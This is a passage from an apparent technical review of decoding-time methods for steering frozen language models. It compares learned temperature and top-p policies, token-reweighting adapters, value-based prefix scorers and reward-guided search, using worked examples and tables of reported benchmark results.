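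Some of the policy's advantage over greedy decoding does not come from learning. Raising the temperature from zero to a fixed 0.3 achieved between 28% and 63% of the policy's gain, depending on the run. Since 0.3 is near the bottom of the policy's range, a fixed temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 might have achieved more. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose 0.3 as a cautious setting for summarization and report no other fixed setting.

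The two runs in which the reward fell during training make this explanation more plausible. On WikiHow, the Qwen policy beat the fixed temperature by 46% even though its reward had dropped by 44% during training. If 0.204 was its score at the end, it had scored about 0.36 at the first evaluation. An untrained network of this kind would probably draw temperatures from around the middle of its range, so the policy's advantage in this run may have come from sampling at a higher temperature, and training may have reduced it. In the other four runs the reward rose by 22% to 57%, which is better evidence that the policy learned something useful, although the results have no confidence intervals.

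A sweep of constant settings would have helped to separate the two effects. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), for example, samples about 1,500 answers from Mistral 7B Instruct for each of 455 mathematics problems at each of 16 temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0. A policy that picked settings at random from the permitted range would have been another useful control. The experiment shows that the learned policy earns more of this reward than greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.3, but it doesn't show whether the policy needs to adapt from token to token or how it would compare with a prefix scorer.

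### Policies rewarded for correct answers

Su and colleagues, also in March 2026, used stronger baselines and a simpler reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. They tested mainly on Qwen3-4B, with competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and programming problems from CodeContests.

The sequence-level policy picks one decoding strategy per prompt and keeps it for the whole response. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent observes a situation, acts once and receives a reward. The policy's inputs are the base model's representation of the prompt and the number of attempts allowed, since a riskier strategy may work better when only one of eight attempts has to succeed.

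Su and colleagues chose which strategies to offer the policy by first testing 180 combinations of temperature, top-p and two other cutoffs on validation problems. They then built a set of six strategies, each time adding the one that solved the most problems the set did not yet cover. For example, if strategy A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves only 4, this procedure picks A and C. B solves more problems than C, but A already solves both of them.

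They trained the policy with REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO. It changes the network's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(r-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and the gradient of each log-probability points toward making that action more likely. If the policy currently solves 70% of problems, a baseline of 0.7 gives every action in a correct response a weight of 0.3 and every action in a wrong response a weight of −0.7. The sequence-level policy takes only one action, so the sum has a single term. The algorithm never needs to differentiate the checker or the base model.

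The next table compares the policy with the fixed strategy that did best on validation problems. It shows the percentage of problems answered correctly at least once in one or eight attempts. With mixed prompting, 30% of prompts include an instruction to reason step by step.

| Task | Best fixed, one attempt | Policy, one attempt | Best fixed, eight attempts | Policy, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
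| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| MATH, mixed prompting | 72.1 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
| CodeContests | 11.4 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| CodeContests, mixed prompting | 14.0 | 19.7 | 29.1 | 32.5 |

The policy did better in all eight comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in six. On MATH without mixed prompting, TURN, an earlier method for selecting the temperature, reached 72.7% with one attempt, and the policy reached 72.9%. Choosing a strategy for each prompt seems to help, but only slightly on mathematics.

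### Choosing a temperature at every token

The token-level policy of Su and colleagues chooses greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.25 for each token. Its inputs are the base model's hidden state and the number of tokens left before the length limit.

This version was much harder to train. When a 500-token response is correct, REINFORCE gives all 500 choices the same credit, although most of them probably made no difference. Su and colleagues could train the policy stably only after they removed problems with extremely sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens for which the base model gave its top choice a probability above 0.95. At those tokens, the temperature hardly affects which token is sampled, so the choice of temperature adds noise to the gradient and little information.

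In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a temperature policy together with the language model. On a model with 4 billion parameters, sampling a new temperature at every token gave an average accuracy of 47.9% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for one temperature per prompt. A policy that first decided whether to change the temperature at all reached 50.8%. Because the language model's weights changed too, these figures don't measure the effect of steering alone, but they suggest that finer control helps only if training can handle the extra noise.

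With these two changes, Su and colleagues got much larger gains than with the sequence-level policy. Their baseline was greedy decoding, the best of the four fixed settings on their validation problems. On MATH, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 71.3% with greedy decoding to 80.8% with the learned policy. With mixed prompting, it rose from 72.1% to 82.3%. Policies that were not given the remaining token budget improved on greedy decoding by 6.7 and 5.9 points.

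When Su and colleagues trained a policy given only the entropy of the next-token distribution, it reached 72.0%, about the same as a fixed setting. A simple rule that raises the temperature whenever the model is uncertain would therefore probably not have done as well as the full policy. The full policy tended to use greedy decoding where entropy was low and keep some randomness where it was high, but Su and colleagues looked for a simple pattern that would explain its choices and found none.

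There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. The token-level policy solved more problems in one attempt (82.3%) than the sequence-level policy did in eight (79.8%), which is surprising for a component that only changes the temperature. The greedy baseline also looks low. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model, without its extended reasoning mode, a score of 84.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The scores are not directly comparable because the problems and set-up differ, but the base model may have been losing marks for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, such as badly formatted answers or responses that hit the length limit. A policy could learn to avoid such failures without reasoning any better. Su and colleagues found that response lengths changed only moderately, which makes the length limit a less likely explanation. They report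 token-level results only for MATH, so it is not yet known whether gains of this size occur on other tasks.

### What temperature and top-p cannot do

No amount of training gets a sampling-settings policy around the limit mentioned earlier, that temperature and top-p preserve the order of the tokens. Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, proved this for top-p and for temperatures below 1, and the argument for other temperatures is just as short. For any two tokens *a* and *b*, sampling at temperature $T$ gives

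$$\log\frac{\pi_T(b)}{\pi_T(a)}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}.$$

If *b* is less likely than *a*, the logarithm on the right is negative and stays negative when divided by a positive temperature, so *b* remains less likely. Top-p multiplies the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order either.

A prefix scorer can reverse the order of two tokens because it adds to the logarithm of their probability ratio, while temperature only divides it. Controlled Decoding adds $\lambda(V(b)-V(a))$. In the three-token example used to explain that method, the log-ratio of *b* to *a* starts at −0.51, and a temperature of 1.2 brings it to −0.43. The scorer, at a steering strength of 2, adds 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1 to the starting value, which brings it to 0.49 and makes *b* the more likely token. The table shows the effect on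 the expected reward, with top-p at 1 throughout.

| Decoder | *a* (value 0.1) | *b* (value 0.6) | *c* (value 0.4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.919 | 0.071 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| Base model, temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.31 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 0.472 | 0.308 | 0.220 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited temperature | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.37 |
| Prefix scorer, strength 2 | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.217 | 0.41 |

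In this example, the best temperature that the policy of Bhardwaj and colleagues could choose is 1.2. Even with no limit on the temperature, the policy would earn less reward than the scorer. No rule that preserves the order can earn more than 0.37 on average, because any such rule is a mixture of always choosing *a*, choosing evenly between *a* and *b*, and choosing evenly among all three, which earn averages of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.37.

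Temperature also adjusts a token's probability without considering what follows it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that lowering it therefore does not necessarily favour the most likely complete response. Suppose 45% of the base model's responses start with token *x* and all continue in the same way, while 55% start with *y* and split evenly between two continuations. The most likely complete response starts with *x* and has a probability of 45%, compared with 27.5% for each of the other two. But lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of starting with *x* from 45% to 40%, because *y* is the more likely first token.

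A sampler also doesn't need to preserve the order of token probabilities to produce readable text. Nadeem and colleagues tested one that removed tokens at random but always kept the most likely one, so a token could be removed while less likely ones remained. By their automatic measures of quality and diversity, it did about as well as top-p and temperature sampling.

### Why many small choices can still raise the reward

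A policy restricted in this way can still do better than any constant setting, because different parts of a response benefit from different amounts of randomness. For example, a solution might have ten calculation tokens and one choice of method, and succeed only if all eleven are correct. At each calculation token, the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. When choosing the method, it gives the correct one 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6.

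Greedy decoding always fails because it always chooses the wrong method. Sampling at a temperature of 1 succeeds 14% of the time, since the model can make a mistake in any of the ten calculations. The best constant temperature, about 0.5, succeeds 27% of the time. A policy that decodes greedily during calculations and uses a temperature of 1.2 for the decision succeeds 42% of the time. No temperature could raise the success rate above 50%, because the wrong method would still be the more likely choice. An accurate prefix scorer with a high steering strength could bring the rate close to 100%.

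Learned policies can vary the temperature within a single response. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, asked a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to write stories in which every sentence began with "Ab". Their token-level policy learned to use temperatures averaging 0.21 for the first token of each sentence, where the rule applied, and 0.55 for the rest. It beat every constant temperature they tried. At high constant temperatures, the model broke the rule too often, and with greedy decoding it followed the rule but wrote duller stories. In the mathematics experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the highest temperatures tended to fall on words such as "assume" and "consider", and the lower ones on calculations and final answers.

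### Other ways to learn the settings

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained their policies on comparisons between responses, a method they call latent preference optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses with different temperatures, and a reward model or an answer checker scores them. Training then uses the responses with the highest and lowest scores. In its simplest form, the loss is

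$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P(\tau^{c})-\beta\log P(\tau^{r})\big),$$

where $\tau^c$ and $\tau^r$ are the temperatures used in the better and worse response, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose the temperatures behind the better response. It is the DPO loss applied to temperatures instead of words.

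On a mixture of school mathematics, story writing and general instructions, both their sequence-level and token-level policies beat every constant temperature. The sequence-level policy did better, using low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy decoding was the best constant setting, at 81.6%, and a sequence-level policy only matched it. The token-level policy scored 80.5%, but it was slightly ahead, at 87.7% against 87.5%, when the model answered each problem eight times and took a majority vote. Su and colleagues found a ten-point gain on MATH. The problems, models and training methods all differ, but the contrast is another reason not to expect such a gain everywhere.

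Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, use no reinforcement learning. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks to a frozen model, one that predicts a temperature for each token and one that predicts top-p. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems, filtered them, and trained the two networks to make the tokens of the remaining solutions as likely as possible. Ordinary top-p sets a token's probability to zero past the cutoff, which gives no gradient to train on, so during training they used a soft version in which the probability shrinks gradually as a token gets further past the cutoff.

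Like Su and colleagues, they had to deal with tokens that the base model already predicted correctly. The best temperature for those tokens is near zero, so including them all would have made the predicted temperatures too low. Training therefore ignored a large share of them, for example 60%. On four mathematics benchmarks, AutoDeco raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.6% with plain sampling to 46.1%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gain was only half a point.

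Wang and colleagues also compared AutoDeco with the best constant settings, a comparison missing from the summarization study. They searched for the best constant temperature in steps of 0.1, then for the best top-p at that temperature. They did this on the test problems themselves, which gave the constant settings an unfair advantage. Without that advantage, AutoDeco still came within one point of their result on every model and dataset, but adapting at every token gained little over a single well-chosen pair of settings. The best pair varied a great deal between tasks. For the Llama model, it was a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics contest, and 0.3 and 0.6 on a set of graduate-level science questions. A learned policy may therefore be more useful to a developer whose users ask for many different things than to one who can tune constant settings for a single task.

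## Policies that reweight the tokens themselves

A policy that supplies its own probability for every token can change how the tokens rank, which temperature and top-p cannot do. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, used a small language model as the policy. They called it an adapter and multiplied its token probabilities by those of the base model:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,\pi_{\text{ad}}(z).$$

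Here $\pi_{\text{ad}}$ is the adapter's distribution, and $Z$ rescales the products as before. Both models read the same prefix and must share a vocabulary. Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 and a neutral word 0.2, while the adapter gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2. The products are 0.003 and 0.04, so the combined model is about 13 times as likely to write the neutral word as the insult.

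During training, the combined model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates only the adapter. Lu and colleagues mostly used Quark, which labels each response with its reward level, trains the policy on the labelled responses, and then generates with the label for the highest level. PPO worked about as well.

With PPO or REINFORCE, the gradient shows how the adapter learns to complement its base model. Let $u(k)$ be the adapter's logit for token $k$. If the decoder draws token $z$, then

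$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(z)}{\partial u(k)}=\begin{cases}1-\pi(k) & \text{if } k=z,\\ -\pi(k) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the combined distribution. Suppose a response earns more than expected. If the combined model gave $z$ a probability of 0.5, the update raises the adapter's logit for $z$ in proportion to 0.5. If the probability was already 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. The adapter therefore learns most where the combined model is undecided, and it need not relearn the grammar and facts that the base model supplies.

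The adapter starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, so adding it changes the output even before training. If it is a copy of the base model, the multiplication squares every probability, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

### The same form as a prefix scorer

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\pi(z)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(z)+\log\pi_{\text{ad}}(z)-\log Z.$$

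Controlled Decoding's sampling rule uses $\lambda V(z)$ in place of $\log\pi_{\text{ad}}(z)$, so any prefix scorer can be rewritten as an adapter. In the three-token example, the values were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the steering strength was 2. Exponentiating twice each value and normalizing gives an adapter with probabilities of 0.180, 0.491 and 0.329. Multiplying these by the base model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and normalizing again gives 0.298, 0.485 and 0.217, the same probabilities as with the scorer. Conversely, dividing an adapter's log-probabilities by $\lambda$ gives scores that steer in the same way.

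The two families differ in how they learn these weights. Controlled Decoding fits its scorer to rewards, and the developer then chooses how strongly to apply it. An adapter is trained to raise the reward of finished responses, with no target for individual tokens, so its log-probabilities may not predict reward accurately.

Training an adapter also sets the steering strength, because the product has no separate $\lambda$. A developer can change the strength after training by weighting the adapter's log-probabilities, as *UniARM* (2026) does with a related kind of model. In the example, a weight of 2 has the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4.

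Other methods share this form but don't use reinforcement learning to train an adapter alongside the base model. *GenARM* (2024) adds a small model's log-probabilities to the base model's, but trains the small model on human preferences between responses. *PITA* (2025) also trains a small guidance policy on preferences, with no separate reward model. *RAST* (2025) trains a small model by itself with reinforcement learning, then adds the resulting change in its logits to a larger model's logits.

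### Reducing toxicity in GPT-2

Lu and colleagues tested their adapter on GPT-2 Large, using prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and the public Perspective API rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest rating per prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It also gives perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model. Lower perplexity is taken to indicate greater fluency.

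| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Fine-tuning with Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |
| Adapter trained with Quark | 0.138 | 3.1% | 11.94 |
| Adapter trained with PPO | 0.125 | 2.9% | 12.47 |

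GeDi and DExperts also steer a frozen model token by token, and the adapter beat both by a wide margin on toxicity and fluency. This doesn't show that a learned policy is better than a value scorer, because only the adapter was trained to improve the Perspective score, which was also the measure of success. GeDi and DExperts used small language models that had learned to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, not value functions trained to predict the Perspective score of a finished continuation.

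The fine-tuned models are a fairer comparison, since they were also optimized for low toxicity scores. The adapter did better than both, but it added a second model as large as the first. It began as a copy of GPT-2 Large, so even before training, the combined model had the sharper distribution that a temperature of 0.5 produces, which alone would tend to lower perplexity. Lu and colleagues did not report results for the untrained combination, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning.

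### Training with a substitute base model

Training an adapter requires the base model's probabilities at every token of every rollout. This would have been too expensive with GPT-3, so Lu and colleagues trained the adapter with a smaller model and switched to GPT-3 afterwards. One version used ordinary GPT-2 as the substitute, and another used a GPT-2 XL model that they had first fine-tuned to imitate GPT-3's outputs (distillation).

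Training with the substitute reintroduces a mismatch that online training should avoid. The adapter learns from text it generates with the substitute, and it learns to correct the substitute's probabilities. For example, if GPT-2 gives an insult a probability of 0.3 where GPT-3 would give it 0.03, an adapter trained with GPT-2 may push the insult down far more than GPT-3 needs. It may also fail to correct faults that only GPT-3 has. Prefix scorers face a similar distribution shift when they learn from the base model's text and then score text from the steered model.

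On the toxicity test, GPT-3 alone had an average maximum toxicity of 0.275. This fell to 0.150 with the adapter trained on GPT-2 and to 0.101 with the one trained on distilled GPT-3. An imperfect substitute was therefore still useful. A closer one reduced toxicity further, although perplexity rose from 10.34 to 12.68. Distillation also requires collecting GPT-3's outputs before the adapter's training can begin.

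Human raters found smaller differences than the automatic evaluation did. On 100 prompts, they rated GPT-3's text less toxic with the GPT-2-trained adapter in 17% of comparisons and more toxic in 9%. With the other adapter, the figures were 18% and 5%. Most comparisons were ties. The ratings agree with the direction of the automatic results, but don't necessarily support their size.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch between a small reasoning model and the larger model it guides by training the small model further on pairs of answers, one from each model. Some pairs favour the large model's correct answer over the small model's wrong one, and others do the reverse. The small model can then learn when to correct the large model's output and when to leave it unchanged.

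Lu and colleagues also used distilled GPT-3 for a task that required writing a sentence with given keywords in a given order, because ordinary GPT-2 could not do this well enough to serve as a substitute. The reward multiplied a score for using the keywords correctly by a score for fluency.

| Model | Keywords correct | Fluency score | Human rating out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% | 94.9 | 2.60 |
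| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 74.0 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3 with adapter | 88.5% | 92.6 | 2.88 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 95.5 | 2.96 |

In 2023, an adapter based on GPT-2 lifted GPT-3 above GPT-4 on the keyword score. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear, because the fine-tuned model was trained on human-written sentences rather than on the reward. A later test paired the open model LLaMA-13B with an adapter based on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and its score rose from 28.7% to 81.5% with no loss of fluency.

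Lu and colleagues also emphasized cost. Fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $156.82, while generating the GPT-3 outputs for distillation cost $28.59. The $28.59 excludes the computation for distilling the model and training the adapter. Training for all five tasks in the study took about 3,000 GPU hours, so these figures don't show that the adapter was cheaper overall.

### Universal Reasoner

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Reasoner*, used the same product of probabilities for mathematics and translation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter adapter, which they call a reasoning module, steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In a second set-up, a 1-billion-parameter Llama module steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For mathematics, they used a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. They trained with the actual base model rather than a substitute.

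They trained the module with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value estimate. For each problem, the combined model writes a group of solutions, eight in this case. GRPO computes the advantage of solution $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}.$$

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the group provides no information about which choices were better.

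The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for the sampled results.

| Method | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.7 | 35.6 |
| With untrained module | 25.5 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Fine-tuned with GRPO | 25.4 | 30.6 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| With trained module | 33.3 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 43.9 |

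The second row is the control that the toxicity experiment lacked. Adding an untrained module helped by at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the trained Qwen module scored 73.0% by itself and the base model 74.4%, but together they scored 84.5%, so the gain can't be explained by the module being better at math than the base model.

The comparison with fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The trained module did better than fine-tuning in three of the four columns, but the fine-tuned Qwen model was slightly ahead with greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model fit a narrow set of solutions too closely, so it performs worse under random sampling. Another possible reason is that adding two models' logits makes the distribution sharper when they agree, which would weaken the effect of temperature.

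Kim and colleagues also trained the two methods under different conditions, penalizing the fine-tuned models for moving away from their starting point but removing this penalty for the module. In one run, the size of the fine-tuned model's gradient jumped to 3,888, while the module's never exceeded 1.5, so better training settings might have helped the fine-tuned model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the difference nearly disappeared. The module averaged 49.7% and fine-tuning averaged 48.9%.

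Training the small model together with the base model seems to help. When Kim and colleagues tried RAST's approach with models of the same sizes, it averaged 36.3% in sampled decoding, compared with 42.7% for their own method. The choice of small model also matters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the average in greedy decoding reached 43.7% without further training, about the same as their ordinary module after training. Training this model with the base model raised the average to 46.9%.

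Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical link between their module and a value function. Suppose training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The module's log-probabilities must then satisfy

$$\log\pi_{\text{ad}}(z)=\lambda\,Q^*(z)+c,$$

where $Q^*(z)$, the optimal soft Q-function, is the expected reward after choosing $z$, minus the cost of further KL divergence, if the best steered model writes the rest. The constant $c$ is the same for every candidate token and so has no effect on steering. Kim and colleagues omit it, but the equation cannot hold without it for rewards of 0 and 1, because $Q^*$ is then never negative and a log-probability is never positive.

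The result explains why a policy could learn the weights of an ideal scorer, but it does not show that this module did. It assumes a KL penalty, which Kim and colleagues switched off in training. Without one, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and no finite $\lambda$ would describe it. As evidence for the link, they found that the module gave correct GSM8K solutions higher total log-probabilities than wrong ones, and that training widened the gap. A value-like module would behave this way, but wrong solutions may also get lower totals just because they are longer.

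### Larger models and combined modules

A module trained with one base model can steer a larger one, although the benefit shrinks. With greedy decoding on the original 3-billion-parameter models, Kim and colleagues' Llama module raised average accuracy by 9.9 points and their Qwen module by 8.3. The Llama module then raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.7% to 35.5%, and the Qwen module raised a 14-billion-parameter model's from 51.1% to 53.6%. The gains may be smaller partly because the new base models differ from the ones used in training, and partly because the larger models already have the abilities the module adds. Training a new module with the larger model would help separate these explanations.

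The module transferred better across languages. After training only on English problems, it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 50.4% on Japanese problems and from 62.4% to 66.8% on Spanish ones. It failed across model families with different vocabularies. When Kim and colleagues used a Llama module to steer a Qwen model by approximately matching the two sets of tokens, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 18.3%. An untrained module lowered it further, to 12.7%, so the training helped, but not enough to make up for the poor match.

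Developers can also combine modules by adding their weighted log-probabilities. Kim and colleagues did this for German mathematics problems that the model had to solve in English, using one module trained on mathematics and another on translation. One problem asked how long it takes to peel and cut 60 potatoes. With only the mathematics module, the model reached the right answer in German. With only the translation module, it wrote in English but replaced the potatoes with carrots and got the answer wrong. Giving each module half the weight produced the right answer in English.

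Adding separately trained scorers in Controlled Decoding is better justified than adding separately trained adapters. If the base model finishes the text, the expected sum of two rewards is the sum of their expected values, so adding two accurate scorers gives an accurate scorer for the summed reward. An adapter's weights, however, depend on how it will steer the rest of the response, so combining two separately trained adapters may not give the same result as training one on both rewards.

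In a medical test, combining modules had mixed effects. A module trained to predict whether patients would return to hospital raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.9%. Adding a module that predicts the length of intensive-care stays lowered accuracy to 44.9% but slightly improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On its own task, the length-of-stay module raised accuracy from 9.6% to 67.8%, but its F1 score was only 16%, which suggests that it mostly learned to choose the most common of the four answers.

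### Scorers and policies on the same task

No published study appears to train both a value scorer and a token-reweighting policy for the same frozen model and reward. Kim and colleagues discuss Controlled Decoding but include no trained value scorer among their baselines. Liu and colleagues compare several prefix scorers with one another and with fine-tuned models, but not with a learned decoding policy.

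*PosteriorBench* (2026) comes close to comparing a prefix scorer with a reinforcement-learned policy on a frozen model. It tests ways of sampling only the responses that show a particular behaviour, in the proportions in which the model would naturally write them. One method, contrastive twist learning, trains a small network on the frozen model's hidden states as a prefix scorer much like FUDGE's. Another trains a policy with rewards, but it adds trainable weights inside the language model, so it is a form of fine-tuning.

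Without a direct test, there are still general reasons to expect prefix scorers and decoding policies to have different strengths. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that methods based on value functions can learn from fewer samples and from text generated by another policy. Training a policy, however, tests the effects of its own choices.

The two kinds of training can also lead to different mixtures of responses. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which introduced contrastive twist learning, points out that PPO optimizes a mode-seeking divergence, which penalizes a policy heavily for writing bad responses but only lightly for leaving out some of the good ones. If a problem has two equally good solutions, PPO may produce a policy that almost always writes the same one. Contrastive twist learning minimizes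 the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalizes leaving out either solution. The difference matters little to a user who wants one correct answer, but more to someone who samples many answers to find different approaches.

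## How the reward reaches each method

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that reinforcement learning gives their policy "task-specific feedback at generation time". This is true during training, but whether it is also true when the trained policy is in use depends on when the system calls the reward function and what inputs that function requires to compute a score.

### One summary in training and one in use

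When the policy trains on a how-to article, it chooses a temperature and a top-p for each token of the summary. The reward function runs only after the summary ends. The largest term in the reward, with a weight of 0.5, is ROUGE-L, which compares the generated summary with a human-written summary of the same article. The length and coverage terms require the article, while the checks for repetition and final punctuation require only the generated summary. PPO then uses the score to adjust the policy.

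When the trained policy is given a new article, there is no reference summary, so the system cannot compute ROUGE-L. It could compute the other reward terms, but only after the last token, and Bhardwaj and colleagues describe no step that does so. The policy takes no reward as input, and a bad summary does not change how it handles the next article.

Controlled Decoding has the same two stages. During training, the reward function scores finished responses, and the scorer learns from those scores. During generation, the decoder calls the scorer, never the reward function. Unlike the sampling policy, the scorer estimates the reward of each continuation, so Controlled Decoding would have the stronger case for receiving feedback during generation if a learned prediction counted as feedback.

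| Method | Reward calls in training | What the reward needs | Reward calls in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | Once per finished response | A length count or a learned reward model | None |
| Summarization policy | Once per finished summary | The article and a human-written summary | None |
| Temperature policy for mathematics | Once per finished solution | The correct answer | None |
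| Adapter that reduces toxicity | Once per finished continuation | The Perspective API | None |
| Best-of-*K* | No steering component to train | A reward that works without a reference | Once per finished candidate |

Only best-of-*K* consults the reward in use, and it does so too late to change any token.

The sampling policy does receive feedback in a weaker sense, because each token it helps to choose changes the prefix, which affects its next choice. This feedback can be valuable, as Su and colleagues found when they gave their temperature policy the number of tokens remaining. But it describes the state of the text rather than its quality, and a prefix scorer also responds to the changing prefix.

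### When the reward depends on a hidden reference

The missing reference summary also limits what either kind of component can learn. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) calls a metric privileged if it needs a reference translation, and unprivileged if it needs only the source sentence and the candidate. ROUGE-L is privileged in the same sense. Suppose a summary would score 0.6 against one plausible reference and 0.2 against another. If both references are equally likely, the best possible prediction is the average, 0.4.

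Leblond and colleagues trained value networks to guide translation from English into German and French. Ordinary beam search did best on privileged metrics, and they attributed this to the value network having to reconstruct hidden information. Other methods, including a tree search, did better than beam search on an unprivileged metric that compared the translation with the source sentence.

A policy does not have to predict the reference explicitly, but it faces the same limit because it can only learn settings that score well on average across the references people might write. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' ablations fits this explanation. For Granite on arXiv papers, a policy trained on ROUGE-L alone scored 0.169, while a fixed temperature of 0.3 scored 0.170. With the full reward, the policy led by about 0.08. The policy may therefore have learned mostly from the reward terms that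 need no reference, although temperature and top-p may also have little effect on overlap with a reference.

### What would make the claim true

If the policy continued to learn in deployment, something would have to score each response, and the system would have to update the policy with the scores. The scores could not come from an answer key, because a system that already had the answer would not need to generate it. Programming is more promising, since a user may supply tests that the program has to pass. A summarizer could use ratings from readers, or the parts of its reward that need no reference summary.

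Even then, the score for one summary would mostly benefit later ones. To improve the same summary, the system would have to write a draft, score it, update the policy and write another, and the policy would probably learn very little from a few drafts. A developer could also update Controlled Decoding's prefix scorer with the same scores, so continued learning wouldn't distinguish the two methods.

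The most ambitious version of the claim is that feedback arrives in time to improve the rest of the same response. This requires scoring unfinished text, which an ordinary reward function does not do. For example, a checker cannot mark "17 × 6 = 10" right or wrong, because the next digit could make it 102. Controlled Decoding trains a scorer to predict the outcome from the prefix. Policy-gradient methods do not score prefixes and instead spread the final reward over the actions that led to it. A third approach gives the prefix to a reward model trained only on finished responses.

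### Applying a finished-text reward to prefixes

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took this third approach. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) considers the base model's *k* most likely next tokens and gives each candidate $z$ the score

$$s(z)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(z)+w\,r(x,y^t,z),$$

where $r(x,y^t,z)$ is the reward model's score for the text with $z$ attached and $w$ is a weight. The decoder picks the highest-scoring candidate or samples from the softmax of the scores. This is Controlled Decoding's rule with a finished-text reward in place of the value. Unlike Controlled Decoding, ARGS does call a reward model while it writes. With ten candidates per token, a 128-token response takes 1,280 evaluations.

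Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model agreed with people's preferences on 74.6% of held-out pairs of finished responses. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good as greedy decoding's 64.3% of the time. As the weight on the reward model's score increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a high weight favours short-term reward, which would be expected if a prefix's score only imperfectly predicts how the response will turn out.

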